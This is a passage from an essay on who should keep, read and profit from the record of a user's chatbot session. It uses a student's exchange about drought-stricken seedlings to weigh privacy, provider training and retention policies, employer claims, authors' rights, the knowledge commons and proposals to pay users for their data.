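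Supporters of custody can concede that the notebook is only a tool. Someone who takes it still harms Otto, because he relies on it to find the museum. The same goes for a student who has built a year of work on a session record. This version of the argument supports keeping a complete, unaltered copy, but it doesn't support secrecy, because the notebook would work just as well for Otto after a stranger had photographed every page.

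### Privacy for unfinished thought

Otto would probably still object to the photographs. Clowes and colleagues imagine him moving his notes to online storage, where companies, hackers and governments could follow his thoughts from a distance. In *Mind my extended mind*, Palermos suggests that information in devices this closely tied to a person's thinking may need the near-absolute privacy that brains have had until now. But Clowes and colleagues point out that a cloud company can't tell which files are part of someone's mind without looking into how that person uses them, which would itself invade the person's privacy.

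The American law professor Neil Richards's argument avoids this problem because it covers intellectual activity in general. In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), he argued that free speech depends on the freedom to develop ideas in private, and that the law should therefore protect records of what people read and think. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), he based the theory on two claims. The first is a value judgement that people should be able to make up their own minds about ideas of every kind, including trivial ones, and to consult others privately as they do. The second is an empirical claim that people who know they are being watched avoid thoughts that others might find deviant, and drift towards the mainstream.

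In a chat, a student who expects a supervisor to read the messages may not ask whether uneven watering could explain everything, because the question might look stupid. They may also drop an odd idea before finding out whether it is good. Richards wrote mainly about governments, but he treated state and corporate surveillance as parts of the same problem because data moves easily between governments and companies.

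The empirical claim is less well supported than the value judgement. Richards drew on novels, on Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and on social research into surveillance. He also borrowed a principle from American free speech law, under which imperfect proof that a rule deters people from speaking is acceptable because silencing them does so much harm. Many of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined recorded something psychological, so chatbot users don't seem very inhibited so far. They may behave differently once they realise who can read their chats, or they may not mind.

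Christakis found that every provider he examined reserves the right for people to read conversations, and that only Gemini warns users about this in its interface. The police, a court or a hacker can also obtain a stored chat. The judge Richard Posner, whom Richards quotes, denied that automated collection invades privacy at all, because a computer isn't sentient and, by sifting the data first, keeps most of it from human eyes. That would be a good answer if only computers handled the student's messages. Posner's point still suggests that human access matters more than storage by itself, so a provider could meet much of the privacy objection by making chats technically unreadable to its staff.

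*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, accepts that privacy helps people develop but considers intellectual privacy too narrow and politically fraught a basis for policy. It recommends limiting technologies that enable broad, indiscriminate surveillance. That narrowness matters less for session records, since so many of them show people thinking something through. A general limit on surveillance might protect the student just as well, without anyone having to decide which chats count as intellectual.

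It is less clear how long the protection should last. McCarthy-Jones argues in *The state can read your mind* that when people type something exploratory and unfinished, including to an AI system, the state should have no more power to read it than to read their minds. This argument best protects the early messages, where the student was still trying out bad explanations. The later messages, which contain a hypothesis ready for testing, have a stronger claim to trade secret protection but look less like unfinished thought.

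Intellectual privacy supports confidentiality, but it doesn't require the student to hold a copy, since a provider that deleted every chat at the end of each day would fully satisfy it.

### Fairness between the student and the provider

A provider that lets nobody read the student's chat might still train on it. The objection would then be that the provider gains a lasting advantage from the student's unpublished work, while the student gets no share of the gain and can't withdraw the work afterwards. If it is unfair to benefit on those terms without the student's real agreement, the provider should need the student's permission to train on the chat.

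Switching to another provider wouldn't avoid this. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Anthropic was the last major provider that didn't train on consumer chats by default, until it changed its policy in September 2025. The student can opt out, but has to know about the setting and use it in time.

A provider can also gain an advantage without training on the user's sessions. Battelle (2025), in *Who Owns Your AI Identity?*, discusses analyst Ben Thompson's description of ChatGPT's memory as a "strategic moat", because that memory is no use to someone who moves to Gemini or Claude. The more the student explains about the greenhouses, the more they lose by leaving. Battelle complains that OpenAI's terms forbid users to extract their data automatically. The student can still request an export and copy the memory entries by hand, so switching is easier than he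 implies, though it would take some effort.

American law has sometimes accepted a similar principle even where nobody owned the information. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a rival's fresh reports and selling them as its own, because the Court thought the agency was trying to "reap where it has not sown". The case concerned direct competitors, and the protection lasted only while the news had commercial value. The student and the provider might not be competitors, though they could be if the provider used its models for its own plant research.

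The provider might reply that the student got useful help, perhaps for free, and that one chat adds almost nothing to a model. A supervisor who discusses the hypothesis also becomes a slightly better supervisor for life, and people don't usually consider that exploitation.

But other scientists would expect the supervisor not to publish the idea first or pass it to a rival, and the student's personal account comes with no equivalent promise. The terms also allow Google to use the student's messages to develop new services, but forbid the student to use Google's answers to develop any machine learning model. If one chat is worth almost nothing to the provider, the provider loses almost nothing by leaving it out. The loss becomes serious only if a large share of users refuse, and in that case their chats are clearly worth something.

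This argument supports giving the student a veto on reuse, or perhaps payment. The veto might only need to last until the student publishes the hypothesis, because the provider can then learn it from the paper like everyone else, and most of the unfairness disappears. If the student never publishes, the veto would need some other end date.

### Keeping the record without owning the idea

These rights can conflict in practice. A provider could give the student a perfect copy of every chat while its reviewers kept reading the chats and its engineers kept training models on them. That would satisfy anyone who cared only about Otto's notebook, but it would not address Richards's concerns. If the provider instead deleted every chat at midnight and never trained on them, it would protect the student's privacy and prevent unfair reuse, but the student would lose the work.

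User custody draws on parts of several arguments, but it gives the student no control over the hypothesis itself. If a rival comes up with the soil fungi hypothesis independently, or gets the same suggestion from a chatbot, the student has no grounds for complaint. Scientists already keep laboratory notebooks that record natural facts nobody owns. Similarly, patients in many countries can get copies of their medical records without owning the diagnosis or the hospital's file.

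Most objections to owning ideas therefore don't apply to custody. Copyright excludes ideas, and the model suggested the fungi, but neither fact matters here because the student isn't asking for a right to stop others from using the ideas. The student only has to show that they contributed to the record and rely on it, not that the chat is literally part of their mind.

The two parts of custody need different amounts of justification, however. Giving the student a copy burdens the provider little and takes nothing away from it, so arguments from labour or reliance can justify it fairly easily. Letting the student decide who else may keep or use the record does take something away from the provider, so it needs the arguments from privacy and fairness, which are more open to dispute. Local storage alone wouldn't settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues favour it, but acknowledge that attackers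 can break into a user's computer as well as a company's servers. For them, the main difference is who has the power to access the data and who is responsible for protecting it.

Giving the student a copy of everything the provider holds is also harder to justify. The student didn't write the model's hidden reasoning, never accepted it and has never relied on it, so neither labour nor the comparison with Otto gives the student much of a claim to it. The student does rely on the labmate's measurements and already has them, but needing a copy doesn't justify letting the student alone decide who else may use them.

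## The case for provider control under contract

People who favour provider control argue that the student and the provider already have a contract covering the forty messages, that the provider should be free to keep and use the record within the contract's terms, and that nobody should own the student's hypothesis itself. They rarely argue that the provider owns the hypothesis, and the large providers don't claim ownership of it in their terms.

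### What the provider puts in

The student asked the questions, but the provider's model wrote most of the words and proposed the fungi. The replies also cost money to produce. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. She called computing power the scarcest resource in AI. If labour and expense give people a claim to what they produce, the provider seems to have a good one.

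This is a fair argument that the student didn't make the record alone, and a decent reason to let the provider keep a copy of what its model wrote. It doesn't justify withholding the record from the student, who supplied the greenhouse results and rejected two bad explanations.

A supplier's costs also don't normally give it rights in what customers make. Camera companies spend heavily on lenses and get no share of the photographs. But an AI can suggest ideas and a camera can't, so a better comparison might be a consultant who proposes an idea in a meeting. The consultant usually keeps their notes and general know-how, the client gets the report, and the contract determines who gets the rest. This comparison largely supports provider control, except that a consultant would normally also promise confidentiality, which the student's personal account lacks.

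### Cheap access in exchange for data

The student may be paying nothing. OpenAI funds its free tier through advertising and commerce. Friar defended the advertisements at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 as a way to reach people who can't afford a subscription. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) quotes Friar as saying that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". On this view, a law that made providers negotiate or pay for every use of a chat would raise prices, and poorer users would lose the most.

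The argument works better for advertising than for training. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, on its free tier and its cheap Go tier. Christakis found that the company personalises them by default and, if memory is on, uses past chats and memory entries to choose them. So the people who see the advertisements pay little or nothing for the service. Training is not tied to free or cheap access in this way, because providers also train by default on the chats of many paying subscribers, and free users who opt out still get the service free.

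A provider could reply that it relies on most people leaving the setting alone, much as a museum with voluntary donations relies on most visitors giving something. That may be true, but a visitor who gives nothing hasn't cheated the museum, and a student who opts out hasn't broken a bargain either. (Whether people know enough about the exchange to agree to it is a separate problem.)

Some companies offer AI while keeping little user data. Axios's *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes how Apple handles requests on the user's device where it can and sends harder ones to its servers. Apple says these servers use the data only to answer and don't let Apple see it. This leaves Apple with less history for personalising later answers. Apple also sells the devices, so its example doesn't prove that a company selling only AI could afford to do the same. But Meta, which depends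 on advertising, has begun rolling out a private chat mode that works similarly.

### Learning from real use

Providers also argue that models improve when developers can see what people actually ask, and that everyone benefits, including people who never contributed a chat. There is good evidence for this. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected prompts that customers had typed into an early version of its service. Paid workers wrote good answers to some of the prompts and ranked the model's answers to others, and the researchers trained the model on both. The workers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

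However, the researchers needed only tens of thousands of prompts, and the workers, not the customers, wrote the example answers. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could probably get that many prompts from volunteers. Claude was also among the leading models before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default. Training on chats by default therefore looks useful but not essential.

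Providers can reasonably reply that volunteers may not be typical users, and that today's models work through long tasks in which a mistake shows up only over many messages. The student rejected the seed-size explanation and gave a reason, which is the kind of correction a single prompt leaves out. So some complete transcripts are useful to a provider, though it may not need this one.

### Records for safety and for the law

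The safety argument is the hardest one for supporters of user custody to answer, because a single message often doesn't reveal misuse. Someone committing fraud may send hundreds of requests that each look ordinary, and a thief with an employee's password looks like the employee until their behaviour becomes unusual. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through stolen business logins, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

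On 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, as it explains in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. This mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic had not been storing their content. Nothing changed for personal accounts like the student's, because Anthropic already kept those chats. Anthropic automatically deletes the retained material after 30 days unless it is investigating a safety problem or is legally required to keep it.

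Anthropic also promised not to train new models on this material or use it for anything other than safety. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quoted that promise and fairly complained that the company had committed to deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The promise matters more here because it treats keeping a chat for safety and training on it as separate things. The safety argument therefore can't justify training as well.

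It also doesn't show that the provider has to hold the record. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors for misuse while storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and describes it as an option for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make storage by Anthropic difficult. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by 23 November. The system entered public beta that week, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Within six months of requiring businesses to let it hold their records, Anthropic had built a way to monitor for misuse without holding them.

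Anthropic's software still has to read the messages, wherever they are stored. Customer storage also works best when the customer wants misuse caught, as a bank would if someone stole a password, and so has good reason to preserve the log. Someone planning fraud from a personal account has good reason to delete it, so a provider can reasonably insist on keeping its own temporary copy of personal chats. It has much less reason to object if the student keeps a copy too, since that leaves the provider's evidence intact. Safety scores might be an exception, because they could teach a fraudster which behaviour gets flagged.

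The law can require longer storage. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. Such an order requires a company to keep a copy, but it doesn't entitle the company to train on the chats or to deny the user a copy.

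The table gives a rough assessment of what each purpose requires.

| Purpose | What the provider needs | For how long | Does it justify training a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the conversation | The earlier messages | Until the student deletes the chat | No |
| Detecting misuse | Full messages, read mostly by software | Weeks, judging by Anthropic's 30 days | No |
| Investigating an incident | Full messages from the accounts involved | Until the investigation ends | No |
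| Obeying the law | Whatever the law or court specifies | While the duty lasts | No |
| Choosing advertisements | The topic, and perhaps some history | Briefly | No |
| Improving models | Selected exchanges, and some whole sessions | Until the training examples are ready | Yes, with valid permission |

Current practice mixes these purposes. At Anthropic, for example, a user who allows training also accepts much longer storage. Christakis recommends that storage length not depend on the training choice, and that users have separate controls for analytics, safety and training. A provider could adopt both recommendations without giving up its safety records.

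### The cost of owning information

Many legal scholars with no stake in AI companies would oppose giving the student property rights in the hypothesis. Lothar Determann argues in *No One Owns Data* (2018) that the law leaves data unowned for good reasons and that new property rights would obstruct speech and innovation. The Max Planck Institute, in its paper on data ownership, also sees no need for new exclusive rights in data.

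Part of the worry is that too many owners can block one another, a problem Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg described in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998). If a medical researcher needs licences from a dozen patent holders, any one of them can stop the project. If every contributor to the student's chat owned their part of the idea, the student might need permission from the provider and the labmate to publish a chapter about fungi. A rival who got the same suggestion from a chatbot might then need permission from the student.

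Property rights in information have brought fewer benefits than their supporters hoped, though critics may have overestimated the harm. In 1996 the European Union created a special right for companies that invest in databases, but when the European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, it could not show that database production had increased as a result. *View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) surveyed American biomedical researchers and found that patents had hardly ever made them delay or abandon a project. They had much more trouble getting materials from other scientists. This counts against provider control, because it suggests that research can suffer more when someone refuses to hand something over than when someone owns an idea.

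Property rights might not protect the student. People can sell or sign away what they own, so a provider could add a transfer of ownership to its terms. Pamela Samuelson made a related point about personal data in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000). Property rights normally make things easier to trade, while people who want privacy usually want to limit where their information goes.

These objections are convincing against ownership of the hypothesis, but they hardly affect the student's claim to a copy of the record. European privacy law already grants a right to that copy without making anyone an owner. The objections can also work against providers, because a company that is the only holder of a record can keep everyone else out by refusing access, even without a property right.

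One weakness of relying on contracts is that only some customers can negotiate them. The businesses that disliked Anthropic's 30-day rule got a new storage system, while the student could only accept or decline a standard form. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes the two companies competing over zero retention as more businesses look to open models that would guarantee them control of their data.

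### A share in customers' discoveries

In January 2026, it briefly seemed that OpenAI might also want a share of discoveries. Friar wrote that as AI moved into areas such as scientific research and drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created", and suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovered with its technology. The Information reported this under the headline *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*, and some people took it to mean that the company would claim a share of anyone's work.

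OpenAI's Kevin Weil denied this. He said Friar had been referring to interest from large organisations, that OpenAI had no such arrangements at the time, and that any future one would be a bespoke agreement that didn't affect individual users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more specific on 3 February, saying that OpenAI might cover a drug company's cost of using its models in return for a royalty, though it had no such partnerships yet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

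Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, doubted that drug companies would agree. The bottleneck is clinical trials, not ideas for drugs, and drug candidates designed with AI do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. He compared the offer to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a percentage of his next book. That is a good reason to expect OpenAI to get a poor price, but not to think the deal would be unfair. Altman described OpenAI as a possible investor in such projects. An investor gets a share because both sides agreed to it beforehand, so this kind of royalty wouldn't depend on whether the model produced the idea, or give OpenAI any claim on customers who hadn't made such a deal.

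OpenAI does not appear to have announced a royalty deal since. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, it has adopted a milder form of outcome-based pricing, in which some large customers pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request. OpenAI also now sells models for biologists, and its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* refers institutions to published usage rates and does not mention royalties. Individual agreements could still contain other terms.

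Providers have started doing drug research themselves. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought two small drug companies in 2026 and announced its own drug discovery efforts in October. It quotes an investor who expects a leading AI company to buy a whole pharmaceutical company in 2027. A provider that makes its own discoveries doesn't need a share in its customers' work to profit from the field, but it may become their competitor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic searches chats for drug leads, and its business contracts treat customers' content as confidential.

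### What this allows the student's provider to do

On default settings, the provider may train on the forty messages and then sell the improved model to a seed company. It has no right to stop the student from publishing the hypothesis or to demand a royalty on a seed coating the student later develops from it.

The terms are less clear about a provider that starts its own plant research. Anthropic's consumer terms let it use content to develop other products, and nobody has tested whether that would cover a seed treatment based on a student's chat. The student's supervisor could get free GPT-Rosalind seats for the lab through OpenAI's plan for American university laboratories. But OpenAI warns that its enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically apply to that plan, so the lab would need to check the terms before uploading the labmate's measurements.

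## The claims of employers, other contributors and the public

Even a complete agreement between the student and the provider about the forty messages would leave out several people with a stake in them. The labmate took the measurements in the draft chapter, and the university may be paying the student to do the research. Biologists wrote the papers that presumably taught the model about soil fungi, and farmers would benefit if someone published the answer. OpenAI's terms settle ownership only between the company and the user, so they neither create nor cancel any of these claims.

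### Work done for an employer

Employers usually have the clearest legal claim. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Work Made for Hire* explains that, in American law, an employer counts as the author of work that an employee prepares within the scope of the job. The Ninth Circuit's *17.11 Copyright Interests—Work Made for Hire by Employee*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, sets three conditions. Creating that kind of work must be part of the job, the employee must do it largely within the authorised time and place, and it must at least partly serve the employer.

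If the student graduates, joins a seed company in California and continues the drought research in a chatbot, the new prompts probably meet all three conditions, so the company would count as their author. But it would get no more than the student could have had, because copyright still wouldn't cover the hypothesis or, very likely, the model's own wording. A freelance consultant would normally keep the copyright, since commissioned work counts as made for hire only if it falls into certain categories and there is a written agreement.

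Employers claim ideas through contracts in which employees sign over their inventions. In California, *Labor Code section 2870*, as reproduced by Public.Law, prevents an employer from claiming an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. But this protection doesn't apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or expected research, or results from work the employee did for the employer. A plant breeder whose contract with a seed company claims inventions would probably have to hand over a seed coating developed on a Sunday, on a personal laptop and in a personal account, but not an unrelated invention such as a bicycle lock.

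The employer usually controls the record of an AI session, whoever owns the ideas in it. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, administrators of work accounts may be able to read, export and remove chats, and to opt in to sharing them with OpenAI to improve its models. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* says that on Claude's work plans, one designated person at the organisation can request exports of employees' conversations and remove an employee's access. Someone who changes jobs could therefore lose access to years of reasoning that the old employer keeps.

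The "user" in user custody could be either the company or the employee here. The company signed the contract and paid for the work, and it needs the records when somebody leaves. The employee did the thinking and may still rely on them. One reasonable compromise would let the company keep everything and the employee take a copy of whatever contains no confidential business information, although in a seed company's drought research that might be very little.

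### Skills that outlast the employee

Employees who leave can generally take their skill with them, while the employer keeps the documents. AI makes the two harder to separate because an employer can now turn some of the skill into a document. An "agent skill" is a package of instructions, examples and scripts that an AI system loads to do a recurring task. The company might use the plant breeder's chats to write an agent skill containing the checks the breeder uses to reject bad explanations, and an AI agent could go on applying them after the breeder has left.

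Employees have already resisted similar data collection at work. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. After weeks of protest and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, the company let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). By September Meta had suspended the programme, after a leak exposed some of the collected information across the company (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

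The protests don't show whether people mind an AI in particular learning from them, because they may object to any surveillance. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each participant worked through a simulated problem from their field. The human resources staff, for example, handled an employee's private complaint about a manager, which the employee had asked them not to file. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from their answers and discussions, and the participants corrected what it had extracted.

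The researchers then asked whether an organisation could add the material to a shared repository. They had randomly assigned participants to share with either human professionals or AI systems. Of the 31 people in the human group, 30 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group (76.7%).

The AI group also expected to lose more control over how others would interpret their knowledge (4.70 against 3.94 in the human group, on a seven-point scale) and more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07 against 3.10). In their written answers, five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, compared with one in the human group. Credit would have made the AI group more willing to share (6.07 against 4.97), and so would being able to correct, restrict or withdraw their contribution later (6.03 against 5.26).

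These results are plausible but fragile. If one fewer person in the AI group had refused, the difference in refusals would no longer have been statistically significant. The difference over credit is the most secure. Both groups were about equally worried that people would reuse their knowledge without its context, so that concern isn't specific to AI. The researchers described the recipient only as "AI systems", which could mean a model that trains on the material or one that looks it up. Participants could also refuse, which employees often can't do.

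A larger experiment also supports this. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed some of 1,039 American workers a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of their staff's work, and showed the others a similar video without that explanation. Among respondents with useful work knowledge in unofficial messages or their personal history of AI prompts, those who had seen the explanation were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. A later version of the experiment, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, offered 971 people a $10 bonus for letting an AI train on their past survey answers. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

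An employer that claims every chat may get less useful chats, because employees who have a choice will do their best thinking elsewhere. Giving employees credit might help. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen describes a trial at a large consulting firm that runs until July 2027. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and half of them receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so.

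Employers can also end up in the student's position. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, warns companies that AI providers are absorbing their know-how. He runs a company that sells privacy and consent software, so he has an interest in alarming them, but he gives a good example. OpenAI analysed 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted them by task and job title, and compared them with the organisations' financial results. A provider can evidently learn a lot about business from its customers without training a model on their chats, although overall patterns of use are very different from any one company's secrets.

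### The authors behind the model

The fungi suggestion probably draws on biologists' papers in the model's training data. The biologists' legal claims are mostly against the provider, for copying their work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same court suggested that training without permission would often be unlawful, because the models could flood the market with competing works.

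None of this gives the biologists a claim to the student's record. They lose nothing if the student keeps a copy of the chat, unless the model reproduced a passage from one of their papers. The student still owes them the ordinary scholarly duty to search the literature and cite it, even if the chatbot didn't name a source. The student also has no claim to priority if somebody proposed the same mechanism in 2019.

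Authors who had no veto over training can fairly ask why the student should have one over the forty messages, when the fungi suggestion came from a model trained on their work. The student could answer that the biologists chose to publish, which invites others to learn from their work, while the chat was private. That seems a fair distinction for scientific papers. It is less convincing for a novelist who published books to sell them, and it wouldn't excuse a provider that trained on pirated copies.

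### The labmate's measurements

By uploading the draft and leaving the default setting on, the student also let the provider train on the labmate's measurements without the labmate's agreement, and the provider had no way of knowing whose they were. Some professions have rules for this. For instance, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into an AI tool that learns from what users type.

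User custody could make things worse for the labmate if the student alone could decide who else may use the record. The labmate should therefore keep a say over the measurements, and the student should have to ask the labmate before sharing them with anyone, including a provider that wants to train on them. Similarly, under European privacy law, a person's right to a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others.

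However, the labmate's say shouldn't extend to the whole chat. Otherwise anyone who had contributed a number could stop the student from publishing the hypothesis. If the record showed where each file came from, the student could remove the measurements before sharing the rest. That would only partly work, because the student and the model discussed the measurements in their own words in later messages.

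The labmate may also need the record to be kept. If the student publishes without giving credit, the chat could show that the narrowing to one family of fungi depended on the labmate's data. A student with sole control could delete the chat. So user custody should come with a duty to preserve the relevant messages once a dispute begins and to let the labmate see them.

### Knowledge as a commons

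The public's claim is harder to define because no particular person holds it. The standard account is *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), by Charlotte Hess and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. A commons here is a resource that a group shares, usually under rules about who may use it and who has to contribute. Ostrom had studied fisheries and irrigation systems that their users managed successfully without private owners or government control. Overfishing can ruin a fishery, but ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so knowledge is more at risk from people who restrict access to it or stop contributing.

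Hess and Ostrom also separated ideas from the artefacts that record them and the facilities that store the artefacts. In the student's case, the hypothesis is the idea, the session record is the artefact and the provider's servers are the facility. On the commons view, the hypothesis should eventually be free for everyone to use, but that doesn't entitle everyone to read the chat. The view does give reason to worry if a few companies own the facilities where much of the world's problem-solving takes place. Timcke takes a Marxian version of this worry further in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, arguing that AI detaches knowledge from the people who have it and turns it into infrastructure that others can own and charge for.

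The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese and with mathematics forums, where they expected ChatGPT to be a poorer substitute. In an early draft, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), they estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. In the version published in 2024, they estimated a 25% fall within six months of ChatGPT's release, a figure also cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

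The decline has since become much steeper. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, people were asking roughly 80% fewer questions than the earlier trend predicted. The fall was larger for widely used languages, for which chatbots have had the most training text. In a sample of questions about Python, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

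The valuable, advanced questions seem to have become rarer too, though not nearly as fast as easy ones. This is based on a rough calculation that assumes the Python shares hold for the whole site. Of every 100 questions the old trend would have produced, about 15 would have been advanced. The site now gets about 20 questions instead of 100, and about 11 of those are advanced.

The 80% figure is a less reliable measure of AI's effect than the 2024 estimate because it compares Stack Overflow only with its own past, not with other sites. Fewer questions also don't necessarily mean less knowledge, since many beginners ask what others have already answered. But a drop in questions is what one would expect if programmers had moved to chatbots, and when a programmer fixes an unusual error in a private chat, other people can't find the solution there.

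Providers can fairly argue that training solves part of this problem, because a model that learns the fix can pass it on to everyone who uses it. But the provider decides who can use the model and at what price, and readers can't see who found the fix or whether anyone disagreed with it. A public archive also lets competing developers learn from the same answers.

User custody wouldn't solve the problem either, because a chat that sits unread on the student's laptop is as useless to the public as one on a provider's server. People who care about the commons should want an easy way for users to publish a solved problem after removing anything confidential. Compulsory publication would take away the privacy people need while an idea is unfinished. The student will publish anyway to get credit, so this option matters more for the many people who solve a problem at work and have no reason to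 write it up.

### Paying people for their data

Some economists would rather pay people for the data they contribute. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that technology companies treat user data as a by-product they are free to collect, when they should treat it as work that deserves pay. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) describes this as a disagreement about who creates the data. Companies think they create it by providing the service, while supporters of "data as labour" think the users do. Unlike the Lockean argument, this one would give the student something like a wage without requiring them to own anything.

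The idea of paying for online content goes back at least to the micropayment schemes of the late 1990s, according to *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019). By 2019 the governor of California had expressed interest in a "data dividend" that would share companies' profits from data with the public.

The obvious difficulty is that the payments would be tiny. Take an invented provider with 500 million users and $20 billion in annual revenue, which sets aside a tenth of that revenue for the people whose chats it uses:

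$20 billion × 10% ÷ 500 million users = $4 per user per year

If the student sends 2,000 messages a year, each one earns a fifth of a cent, and the forty messages about seedlings earn eight cents. Even if the provider handed over its entire revenue, leaving nothing for computers or staff, each user would get only $40. Paying only the most useful 1% of users would raise the payment from $4 to $400, but everyone else would get nothing, and the provider would have to judge whose chats were useful.

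Supporters of collective bargaining reply that users are weak because they negotiate alone. Suppose two plant breeders have equally good records of how to diagnose a failing crop, and a company could build a product worth $100,000 from either set. Once the company has one set, the other adds nothing. Neither breeder can ask for much, because the company can go to the other. If they bargain together, they can withhold both sets and deny the company the whole $100,000.

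Cullen and colleagues reach this conclusion with a formal model of one firm and its workers over two periods. The firm trains an AI on what workers reveal in the first period, which lets it pay them less in the second. If each worker owns and sells their own data, they stop hiding what they know. But each sale weakens the other workers' position, and all of them can end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist. If they own the data collectively, the firm can't use any of it without an agreement, and in the model both sides gain. Yet 70% of the workers who saw the video about AI training supported an individual right to sell their data, the most popular of the three policies the researchers offered.

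The model leaves out disagreements within the group, and a chatbot's users would be much harder to organise than one firm's staff. A provider needs only some people's chats, so it could ignore a cooperative of ten million users and train on everybody else's. American competition law protects unions of employees, but it may treat independent sellers who agree on a price as a cartel. A group with specialised knowledge, such as plant breeders, would have a better chance of bargaining successfully than users in general.

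Several models for such groups already exist. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) mentions MIDATA, a health data cooperative whose members pool their records, and proposals for data trusts and data unions. Such groups needn't ask for money. A plant breeders' cooperative might demand credit, shorter storage or a public archive of solved problems, any of which would probably be worth more to its members than $4 a year.

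A cooperative's main threat would be to withhold its members' data or redirect it, for example to a competitor, as *Data Leverage* (2020) describes. To do that, members would need complete, usable copies of their sessions and a way to stop the provider from using its own copies. They would also need permission from people like the labmate, because a cooperative can't bargain with measurements its members had no right to share.

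## How much of the result the user made

The labour argument for the student and the provider's reply both depend on being able to work out how much of the hypothesis the student made. The two sides agree about what happened in the forty messages but disagree about how much each kind of work counts.

### Coding the student's session

At least six kinds of work can go into a result like this one: posing the problem, supplying facts (such as the weight of the seeds), proposing possible answers, selecting which answer to pursue, checking an answer against the evidence, and wording the result. The table shows a shortened version of the session coded by these kinds of work.

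| Step | What happens | Kind of work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student asks why some seedlings recover from drought faster | Posing the problem | Student |
| 2 | The model suggests larger seeds | Proposing | Model |
| 3 | The student rejects this, having weighed the seeds | Supplying facts; checking | Student |
| 4 | The model suggests uneven watering | Proposing | Model |
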